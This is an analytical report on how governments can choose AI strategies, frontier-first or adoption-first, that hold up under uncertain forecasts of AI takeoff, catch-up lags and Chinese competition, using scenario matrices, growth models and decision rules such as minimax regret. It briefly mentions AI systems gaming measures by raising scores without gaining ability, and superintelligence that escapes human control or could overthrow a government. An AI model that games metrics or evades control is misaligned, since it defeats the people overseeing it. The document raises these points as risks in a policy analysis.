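# National AI strategies that hold up whether AI advances quickly or slowly

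## Why the right AI strategy depends on forecasts

A national AI strategy is the set of choices a government makes about advanced artificial intelligence: which projects it supports at home, which foreigners may buy chips and models and on what terms, and how quickly its own agencies, armed forces and firms adopt AI. Most of the debate concerns how the United States should compete with China, but every other government also has to decide whose technology it will depend on. These choices take years to show results and are hard to undo. A large data centre takes years to plan, power and build, and exported chips are rarely recovered. Governments therefore have to commit before they know how AI will develop, and the best choice if it develops one way can be a poor choice if it develops another way.

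### Models, chips and the unknowns

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers make them by training, the computation that creates or improves a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterward.

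Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference need compute, meaning AI chips and the data centres that house them. A country short of chips therefore struggles both to train the best models and to serve large numbers of users with the models it has.

Forecasters argue mainly about the timeline and takeoff speed. The timeline is how long until AI can do most of the work of human experts, including AI research. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once it does much of its own research. That improvement could take months (a fast takeoff) or many years (a slow one). A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. AI could match human researchers in 2028 and then improve slowly, or match them in 2040 and then improve quickly.

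The usual argument for a fast takeoff describes a feedback loop. The Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil explains it, though he doubts it, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). With the stock of chips and data roughly fixed, better AI systems use that stock more efficiently to do AI research, which yields better systems, and the cycle continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) notes that this belief is common among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

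A third unknown is the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader has reached. Followers can catch up by doing their own research, stealing model weights, or using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even with only two cases for each unknown (early or late, fast or slow, easy or hard to copy), there are eight possible worlds.

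### The case for building the best AI first

A frontier-first strategy prioritizes building the most capable AI before rivals do, while an adoption-first strategy prioritizes getting a country's AI widely used at home and abroad. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats these as two theories of how countries win the AI competition. It describes the United States as concentrating on the frontier and China as focusing increasingly on deployment at scale.

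The fullest recent argument for frontier-first is *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, a company with a stake in that strategy. It begins by observing that model capability has risen with compute for more than a decade, and that most of the gains came from using more of it. The United States and its allies lead in compute. One analysis Anthropic cites put Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic doesn't think Chinese developers can make up the shortage with better algorithms, because finding them takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Finally, *2028* argues that a short lead will turn into a long one as AI systems do more of the research, because the side with more chips can run more and better artificial researchers, whose discoveries let it get more out of its chips.

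Anthropic believes that a US lead over China of "at least several months" could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028, provided the US government closes gaps in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. Computer security shows most clearly why such a lead matters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution, because developers in a close race feel pressure to skip safety tests.

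Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from the policies it recommends, so its argument deserves close scrutiny. Some steps are stronger than others. Analysts can measure the gap in chip production, but the claim that AI-driven research will compound that gap into a lasting lead is a prediction about takeoff speed. Anthropic also doesn't rest its strategy entirely on having the most capable models. It ranks model intelligence first among four fronts, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit there by adopting near-frontier systems faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

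### The case for spreading it widest

The best-known argument on the other side comes from history. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made it in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which is about general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving and find uses across the whole economy. Ding argues that their large productivity gains come decades later and from many industries at once, so the gains go to the country that spreads the technology most thoroughly. He disagrees with the common view that a country rises by inventing such a technology first and dominating the new industry around it.

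Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, then the most prominent science, yet the United States became the foremost economic power. Ding credits the many ordinary mechanical engineers who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. In the 1980s Japan was so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips that many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, according to Ding, because American firms used computers across far more of the economy. Ding thinks the decisive asset is a broad base of competent engineers, supported by schools and standards, and that a few brilliant laboratories cannot substitute for it.

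Several writers have reached similar conclusions about AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the contest a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for it. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that reorganising work around AI will take decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, an early adopter of AI agents. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races with China and find that the United States leads in only one, the race to innovate, and only narrowly. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to developing countries that American investors neglect. Kahl and Mitre also quote David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who applies the idea to exports and defines winning as 80 percent of the world using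 American technology.

Ding's argument is weaker for AI because steam engines, lathes and computers could not spread widely until people learned to use them. Training engineers and rearranging factories took a generation. An AI system that could do the work of the engineer who installs it might spread much faster, and a country could then import the skills that Ding thinks it must cultivate. Whether such systems will arrive soon enough to matter is again a question about timelines. Laws, old equipment and caution would slow even these systems.

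### What a lead is worth

The choice depends greatly on takeoff speed because a faster takeoff makes a lead worth more. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest follower. At the ordinary pace of research, the lead is worth six months of progress, which matters in a few fields, such as computer security, but hardly at all in most. If AI then takes over the leader's research and speeds it up *k* times, the same lead becomes worth 6*k* months of ordinary progress. With *k* at 2, that is one year. Erdil's ten years of progress in six months makes *k* equal to 20, which puts the follower ten years behind.

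The follower is still only six months behind, however. With enough chips, it can go through the same burst six months later, and if the loop reaches a ceiling, it limits both countries. Frontier-first works as its supporters hope only if the follower lacks the compute to run the loop at all, or if the leader uses those six months to do something lasting, such as securing its networks, building an unassailable stock of weapons or chips, or negotiating a deal from a position of strength. Theft and distillation can spoil the plan in either case by shortening the lag.

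An adoption-first strategy depends more on time than on a technical lead, because its returns come from retrained workers, rebuilt production lines and foreign customers who stay. If AI progress is gradual and rivals copy each new model within months, a government that concentrated on the frontier will have paid for a series of short-lived leads while its competitor's cheaper systems became the standard elsewhere. If the takeoff is fast, a government that favoured sales over its lead may have exported the chips it most needed, and its well-trained users will be working with systems far inferior to a rival's.

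### How far apart the forecasts are

In late 2026, experts disagree about the timeline and the takeoff, and some have changed their forecasts substantially within months. A government therefore cannot simply pick the strategy that matches an agreed forecast.

For example, Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers on his podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human experts, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Progress was quickest where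 a computer can check the answer, and Patel thinks AI research is mostly work of that kind, because a computer can check whether a new training recipe lowers the error.

He also points to evidence from inside the companies. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

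In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic who argues that choosing the right measure is most of the work, because a system can raise its score without becoming more able. Patel offers measures that are harder to game, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This answers part of the objection, but he admits that the model that can solve Millennium Prize problems still cannot do his video editor's job. His forecast depends on gains in AI research carrying over to such jobs within about a year.

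Erdil accepts much of the evidence but expects a longer timeline. In the debate Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of that explosion above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays the estimate of Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

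These people are forecasting somewhat different events, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but they differ enough to matter. A ten-year programme of training and re-equipment that begins in 2027 ends three years before Erdil's median and seven years after Patel's date. Erdil's view does not justify ignoring the early case, since few governments would neglect a one in five chance of an upheaval on that scale. He and Kokotajlo agree on this point.

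Measurement may not settle the matter, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year before the change and roughly 14% a year after it.

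This might be the early stage of a feedback loop, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation. But OpenAI's products improved greatly in those years through the later stages of training, so the measure leaves out a lot. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

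Two broader indices of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, so better prediction doesn't necessarily improve their work by the same amount. If gw is right, the steep stretch should end when OpenAI exhausts its backlog, but if AI-driven research is the cause, the stretch should continue or steepen. Another year of data may show which explanation is correct, but some officials must decide on licences before then.

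Even a single company's progress can be hard to judge. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google DeepMind safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Both statements can be true, since AI may speed up many tasks while people remain the bottleneck for the whole, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the systems improve themselves without people. But an official who read only the October report would probably plan for a slower takeoff than one who read only the interview.

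### What a government can do about it

Governments would act on these forecasts with ordinary policy tools. Chip licences let a government refuse, cap or attach conditions to exports of compute. Model licences let it decide who may use the strongest models or whether a developer may publish the weights. Loans, guarantees and tax credits can bring a data centre or a power plant to one place instead of another; Kahl and Mitre would use them to help build digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Procurement puts AI into the government's own offices and armed forces. Diplomacy can align allies' export rules, open markets and set limits with a rival that neither side would accept alone. Officials can tighten a licence next month, but they cannot retrieve weights that a company has already published, and a power plant needed in 2029 has to be financed in 2026.

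A government sure of Patel's date might direct all of these towards the frontier, and one sure of Erdil's median might direct most of them towards adoption. No government can be sure of either, so the alternative is a hedged strategy, a mix of measures that does tolerably well in several futures without being the best in any one. Some mixes will only combine the drawbacks of both pure strategies. Which mixes would still leave a country in a tolerable position if the forecast behind them were wrong?

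## The futures a strategy is tested against

To find out whether a strategy would still work if its forecast is wrong, a government first has to set out the other futures it might face. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government before studying law, offer a way to do this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026). They reduce the arguments about AI strategy to three questions with two answers each.

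### Three questions, eight worlds

Three questions, each with two possible answers, define eight futures. The first is whether AI progress will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for an extended period, leaving systems that excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgement and some physical work. The second is whether a breakthrough is easy or hard for a rival to copy. Theft, distillation and clever training on older chips might make copying easy, but it would be hard if capability depended on hardware, data and expertise that are difficult to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate what Americans invent.

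Sullivan and Feldman recommend different policies for each world. In the table, "plateau" means AI levels off, and a dash means they give no specific advice on the point.

| World | Export controls | Diffusion abroad | Openness | Frontier spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | As tight as officials can enforce, across the whole chip supply chain | — | Military-style secrecy; weights hardened against theft | Possibly a second Manhattan Project |
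| 2. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | Protect compute; stop China buying failed firms' intellectual property | Selective: secure access for allies and partners | Guard weights | High, with room to slow down for safety |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise a way to buy time | Work with allies and China to keep it from rogue states and nonstate groups | — | High, with matching spending on defences |
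| 4. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | — | Fast, before Chinese systems fill the gap | — | Holding back is more attractive, but risky |
| 5. Plateau, hard to copy, China racing | Keep, without hindering deployment abroad | Fast | Guard weights | Substantial, but below emergency levels |
| 6. Plateau, hard to copy, China not racing | — | Measured: safe systems for partners | Partners get access; critical elements stay at home | Attention can move to safety and applications |
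| 7. Plateau, easy to copy, China racing | Less benefit; may even hurt diffusion | A core aim of foreign policy, with public finance | Publish or widely license safe versions | Match or exceed China's pace |
| 8. Plateau, easy to copy, China not racing | — | The main contest | Open models probably dominate | Follows expected revenue |

Some of this advice reverses when a single answer changes. In Worlds 5 and 7, AI levels off and China races, and the two worlds differ only in how hard copying is. If copying is hard, export controls slow China down and model weights are worth protecting. If it is easy, controls achieve less and might obstruct the foreign sales that would then decide the contest. Secrecy also achieves little in that case, so Sullivan and Feldman suggest publishing safe versions of important systems.

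The right pace of diffusion depends more on whether China is racing. If it is, and copying is hard and AI levels off, the United States has reason to spread its systems quickly, before foreign customers come to depend on Chinese ones. If China is not racing, the United States can take its time and make sure the systems it spreads are safe. Frontier spending varies mostly in amount, from national mobilisation in World 1 to whatever the expected revenue justifies in World 8. Sullivan and Feldman see room for the United States to hold back on its own only where China is not racing.

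### From eight worlds to one policy

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each proposal makes sense in it. Officials should then look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, such as World 1, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by sorting policies according to whether they work in several worlds, whether a later government could reverse them, and how much damage they would do if the base case were wrong.

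An official whose base case is World 7 would probably approve a proposal to publish the weights of the best American model. In World 1, though, publication would irreversibly give a rival the decisive technology. The procedure therefore favours waiting, or publishing a less capable model. Strict export controls are easier to reverse. If World 7 turns out to be real, the government can relax them, although customers who have moved to Chinese suppliers may not come back.

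Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight, while the intelligence agencies would watch the pace of frontier progress, the speed of copying and the direction of Chinese investment. They do not assign odds to the worlds or give a rule for weighing a moderate loss in a likely world against a disaster in an unlikely one. A government would have to add one, such as choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

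### How far behind the followers are

Analysts have measured the question about copying more closely than the other two. Most of their estimates for 2026 put Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. Every model to lead that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its previous study.

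The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistically resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 index points. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress.

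The choice of tests matters even more. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model equalled American systems about two months old, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), so it has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On this measure, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's, so an eight-month lag can mean a large difference in ability.

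GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek scored within three percentage points of each other on three mathematics competitions. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported.

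News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in scores, which can shrink when the leader and follower both near a test's maximum score, even if the follower remains as many months behind.

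The lag is similar in computer security, where a few months may matter most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

A follower's lag in months doesn't show what it can already do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests that the British and American institutes ran in July. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Yet in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack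 on a small simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A defender of a weakly protected network has to worry about that success even though better models exist.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes keep their strongest models private, so the true gap may be wider. It may also grow. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) estimates a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories.

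A lag of four to eight months is neither clearly "easy" nor clearly "hard". It is long enough to patch critical software before a rival can attack it with an equally good model, but far too short to build a new chip industry. A follower that catches up in that time may still lack the chips to run its model widely.

### When a lead becomes permanent

Whether a lead of a few months fades or grows depends on what the leader gains from it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this mathematically for RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that compounds and widens the income gap until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. This can happen without conquest or coercion.

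The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them on a logarithmic scale: the quality of their AI technology (*x*), how extensively their economies use it (*z*), and their hardware capacity (*h*). The leader begins with a head start lasting between three months and two years. After that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, with *y* as the income gap:

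- Technology: *x*′ = *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)
- Deployment: *z*′ = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- Hardware: *h*′ = *ch* + *μy*

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* (Sytsma writes them as *λ* with subscripts) describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes as the follower learns and invests. With *a* at −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive *a* means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which is the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. The remaining terms link the gaps. Wide use of AI yields lessons that improve it (*β*), better AI can be put to more uses (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). The *τ* term acts as a brake when the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in hardware.

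If hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge only when *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Sytsma always assumes that *b* is negative, so a positive *a* breaks these conditions. The gap can also grow without self-improving AI if the loop between use and improvement is strong enough to make *βρ* greater than *ab*. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

Scarce hardware changes the calculation because the leader learns only from the AI it can run. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens when *βμ* exceeds *a*(*c* + *μ*). In this case the leader spends its income on data centres, which let it use AI more widely, and wider use improves its technology and raises its income.

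In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a hardware shortage is enough to keep the leader from pulling away. He sets *a*, *b* and *c* at −0.15, *β* at 0.2, *ρ* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, *βρ* is 0.08, which is greater than *ab* at 0.0225, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, *βμ* is 0.01, which is less than *a*(*c* + *μ*) at 0.015, so the lead would shrink very slowly.

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The blocs converged in 20 to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. With a three-month head start and slow investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% of runs. With a two-year head start and fast investment, it did so in 62% of runs.

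These results show that the value of *a* matters more than the length of the lead. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *a*. Of the rest, 80 got there by turning income into hardware and only two through the development flywheel. The results seem to support a frontier-first strategy strongly, but the percentages depend heavily on the values that Sytsma sampled. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were positive and bound to diverge. He based the upper limit partly on his own assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed from automated AI research. The results therefore don't mean that the real world has an 80% chance of permanent dominance.

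In the model, wide deployment rarely produces a hundredfold lead unless the leader also expands its hardware. This supports combining adoption at home with building data centres. The result is less informative about selling AI to other countries, because the model's two blocs do not trade goods or services.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A broad campaign to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and learning from use prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of runs when *a* was negative, but in only 6% when it was positive. Restricting the leader's access to third markets worked in only 15% of runs when *a* was negative and under 1% when it was positive. Acting earlier helped, and when *a* was positive, the strongest version of the campaign worked in about a quarter of runs if it began soon enough. A government that waits for proof that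 AI is improving itself may therefore find that its best measures no longer work.

### What the eight worlds leave out

Sytsma's *a* can take any value, while Sullivan and Feldman allow only superintelligence or a plateau. In Sytsma's intelligence-explosion scenario, *a* is 0.1, which by itself doubles the technology gap on his logarithmic scale about every seven years. At 0.5, the gap doubles in less than 18 months. Both could end in superintelligence, but the slower path leaves far more time for adoption to bring benefits. Sullivan and Feldman's matrix doesn't separate a slow climb to superintelligence from a fast one, or an early start from a late one. Erdil's future, with full automation around 2040, could fall into the same world as one with full automation in 2028, though a power plant started today would be useful only in Erdil's.

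The question about copying has a similar problem, because it combines the difficulty of matching a model with the difficulty of matching the chips, skills and infrastructure behind it. Sullivan and Feldman recognise the difference in World 3, where they call chip controls essentially useless if China has built its own computing industry, but still helpful if copying is easy because of theft or distillation. The current evidence fits neither answer well, because Chinese models are only months behind while Chinese chip production is much further behind. Sullivan and Feldman sensibly suggest treating each answer as a probability, but a government that does so needs more than the table to choose a policy.

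Policy also changes the odds, which is a harder problem. Tighter chip controls make copying harder, and Anthropic's forecast of a longer American lead depends on them. China also responds to what the United States does. Suppose the chance that China races is 40% if Washington holds back and 80% if Washington launches a crash programme. An analyst who gave World 1 the same odds under both policies would miss one of the programme's main drawbacks. Sullivan and Feldman accept that American decisions can shape the future "at least on the margins", and they expect China to start racing almost at once if the United States reaches superintelligence. So the answer to the third question partly depends on the policy the matrix is meant to help choose.

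The most serious omission is the possibility that even the country that builds a superintelligence doesn't control it. Sytsma assumes this won't happen and says his results depend on solving the control problem. Sullivan and Feldman discuss it in World 1, where they consider an agreement with China to limit development while safety work catches up. They also suggest that a later version of the matrix might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. But their current worlds differ in who can reach superintelligence and how quickly others can follow, not in whether it is safe to build.

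That distinction could change the advice. Suppose racing raises the chance of being first by *p* and the chance of catastrophe by *q*, and that catastrophe would be *n* times as bad as coming second. Racing is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *nq*. If *n* is 10 and racing makes a country 20 percentage points more likely to be first, an added catastrophe risk of two points cancels the benefit. Sullivan and Feldman warn that faster progress makes accidents more likely, so a crash programme could be the wrong choice even in World 1, the future for which they consider it.

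## How to choose when the odds are unknown

Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds show where the best advice changes, but a government still needs a rule for choosing when it can't say how likely each world is. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the results. AI strategy has all of these problems. Besides the disputes among forecasters, officials disagree about how much safety or income a technical lead is worth.

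### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

An invented example shows how the main rules work. A government considers three futures and can choose a frontier-first strategy, an adoption-first strategy or a hedge between them. Payoffs are in points, and higher is better.

| Strategy | A: fast takeoff, hard to copy | B: slow takeoff, hard to copy | C: slow takeoff, easy to copy | Largest regret |
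|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 100 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| Adoption-first | 20 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Hedge | 70 | 65 | 65 | 30 |

If one strategy did at least as well as another in every future and better in some, the government could drop the worse one. Decision theorists agree on that much, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). No strategy in the table drops out this way, so the government needs a further rule. Write *w*(*c*, *s*) for the payoff of strategy *c* in future *s*, and *π*(*s*) for the probability of that future. The usual rules are:

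- Expected value: choose the *c* with the largest sum of *π*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*) over all futures.
- Maximin: choose the *c* with the largest min*ₛ* *w*(*c*, *s*), which is its payoff in its worst future.
- Minimax regret: choose the *c* with the smallest max*ₛ* [*w*\*(*s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)], where *w*\*(*s*) is the best payoff that any available strategy achieves in future *s*. The difference in brackets is the regret.

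Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but rough ones are sometimes enough. Suppose that only A and C are possible, and that A has probability *p*. The expected value is then 20 + 80*p* for frontier-first, 90 − 70*p* for adoption-first and 65 + 5*p* for the hedge. The hedge is best when *p* is between 1/3 and 0.6. Two officials who put the chance of A at 35% and 55% can therefore both choose the hedge, even though they disagree about the forecast.

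Maximin needs no probabilities. In the table it favours the hedge, whose worst payoff is 65, while each of the others can fall to 20. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says this rule is tempting when nobody can assign odds but has serious problems. One of them appears if the government adds a future in which nobody controls the most advanced AI and the payoffs are 0 for frontier-first, 2 for the hedge and 3 for adoption-first. Maximin then favours adoption-first, so the government would give up 50 points in A to gain one point in a future where every strategy ends in disaster.

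Minimax regret avoids this mistake. It selects the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a strategy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. The best payoffs in A, B and C are 100, 70 and 90. The hedge falls short of these by 30, 5 and 25, so its largest regret is 30, compared with 70 for frontier-first and 80 for adoption-first. Regrets in the disaster future are at most three points, so including it does not change these maximums.

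Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules on random problems with three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios. They drew every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when the planner minimised the worst cost and 0.329, about 4% lower, when the planner minimised the worst regret. These problems were much simpler than any real policy decision.

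The drawback of both rules is that they ignore even good evidence about the odds. If A had a probability of 90% and C had 10%, frontier-first would be worth 92 points and the hedge only 69.5, but minimax regret would still select the hedge.

### Testing a plan until it fails

A government can't fit its real choices into nine numbers, because takeoff speed and the catch-up lag vary continuously and a strategy contains dozens of separate decisions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed robust decision making for problems of this size. They start with a plan and look for futures in which the plan would fail, whereas most analysis starts with a forecast and derives a plan from it.

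The decision-makers first list the policies they can set, the uncertainties outside their control, the standards by which they will judge results, and the possible relationships among these. For AI, the policies might include chip licences and loans for data centres, and the uncertainties would include takeoff speed, the catch-up lag and the price of electricity. People with different values can keep different standards.

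A computer model then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy. Nobody has to agree on how likely any of them is. The computer searches for scenarios in which a promising strategy does much worse than the alternatives, and the analysts work out what those scenarios have in common. They might find, for example, that an export plan fails mainly when takeoff begins before 2029 and rivals need more than a year to catch up. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

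The repair is often to make the plan adaptive, with signs to watch for and a response prepared in advance. Suppose the government in the invented table adds a standby rule to its hedge that moves chips from foreign customers to research at home if a fast takeoff begins. The rule raises the hedge's payoff in A from 70 to 85 but lowers it by two points in each of the other futures. The largest regret falls only from 30 to 27, because it now occurs in C. The next repair should therefore deal with cheap copies, since further spending on the fast takeoff would not reduce the largest regret.

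Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tried, from staying the course to a crash effort, performed well across the futures. They then tried setting a ten-year environmental milestone and adjusting policy every year to reach it. A search found cases where that strategy also did badly, so they added a safety valve that made the effort depend on its cost. The new strategy compared well with the alternatives over a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. A group of RAND experts then made up surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the strategy against those. It still failed in some futures, and for these the team described the bet that officials would be making if they accepted the risk.

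This procedure relies less on doubtful numbers than a forecast does. An analyst applying it to Sytsma's simulations, for example, would pay less attention to the share of runs that diverged and more to what set those runs apart, which was whether better AI sped up its own improvement. But the search can find only failures that the model allows. Sytsma's model rules out people losing control of AI, so searching its runs could not reveal a strategy that fails for that reason.

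### Where minimax regret goes wrong

Analysts who test strategies against many possible futures still have to decide what counts as doing well. They often measure this by regret, so its known faults matter.

One fault of minimax regret is that it can favour a strategy that no set of probabilities would support. If the hedge's payoff in A fell from 70 to 40, its largest regret would rise to 60, which is still the smallest of the three, so the rule would still favour it. But a weighted average of 30% of frontier-first's payoffs and 70% of adoption-first's gives 44, 67 and 69, all higher than the hedge's 40, 65 and 65. Whatever the odds, this average is worth more than the hedge, so at least one of the two pure strategies must be worth more too. If the payoffs already reflect how strongly the government wants to avoid bad outcomes, it should not choose the hedge, even as insurance.

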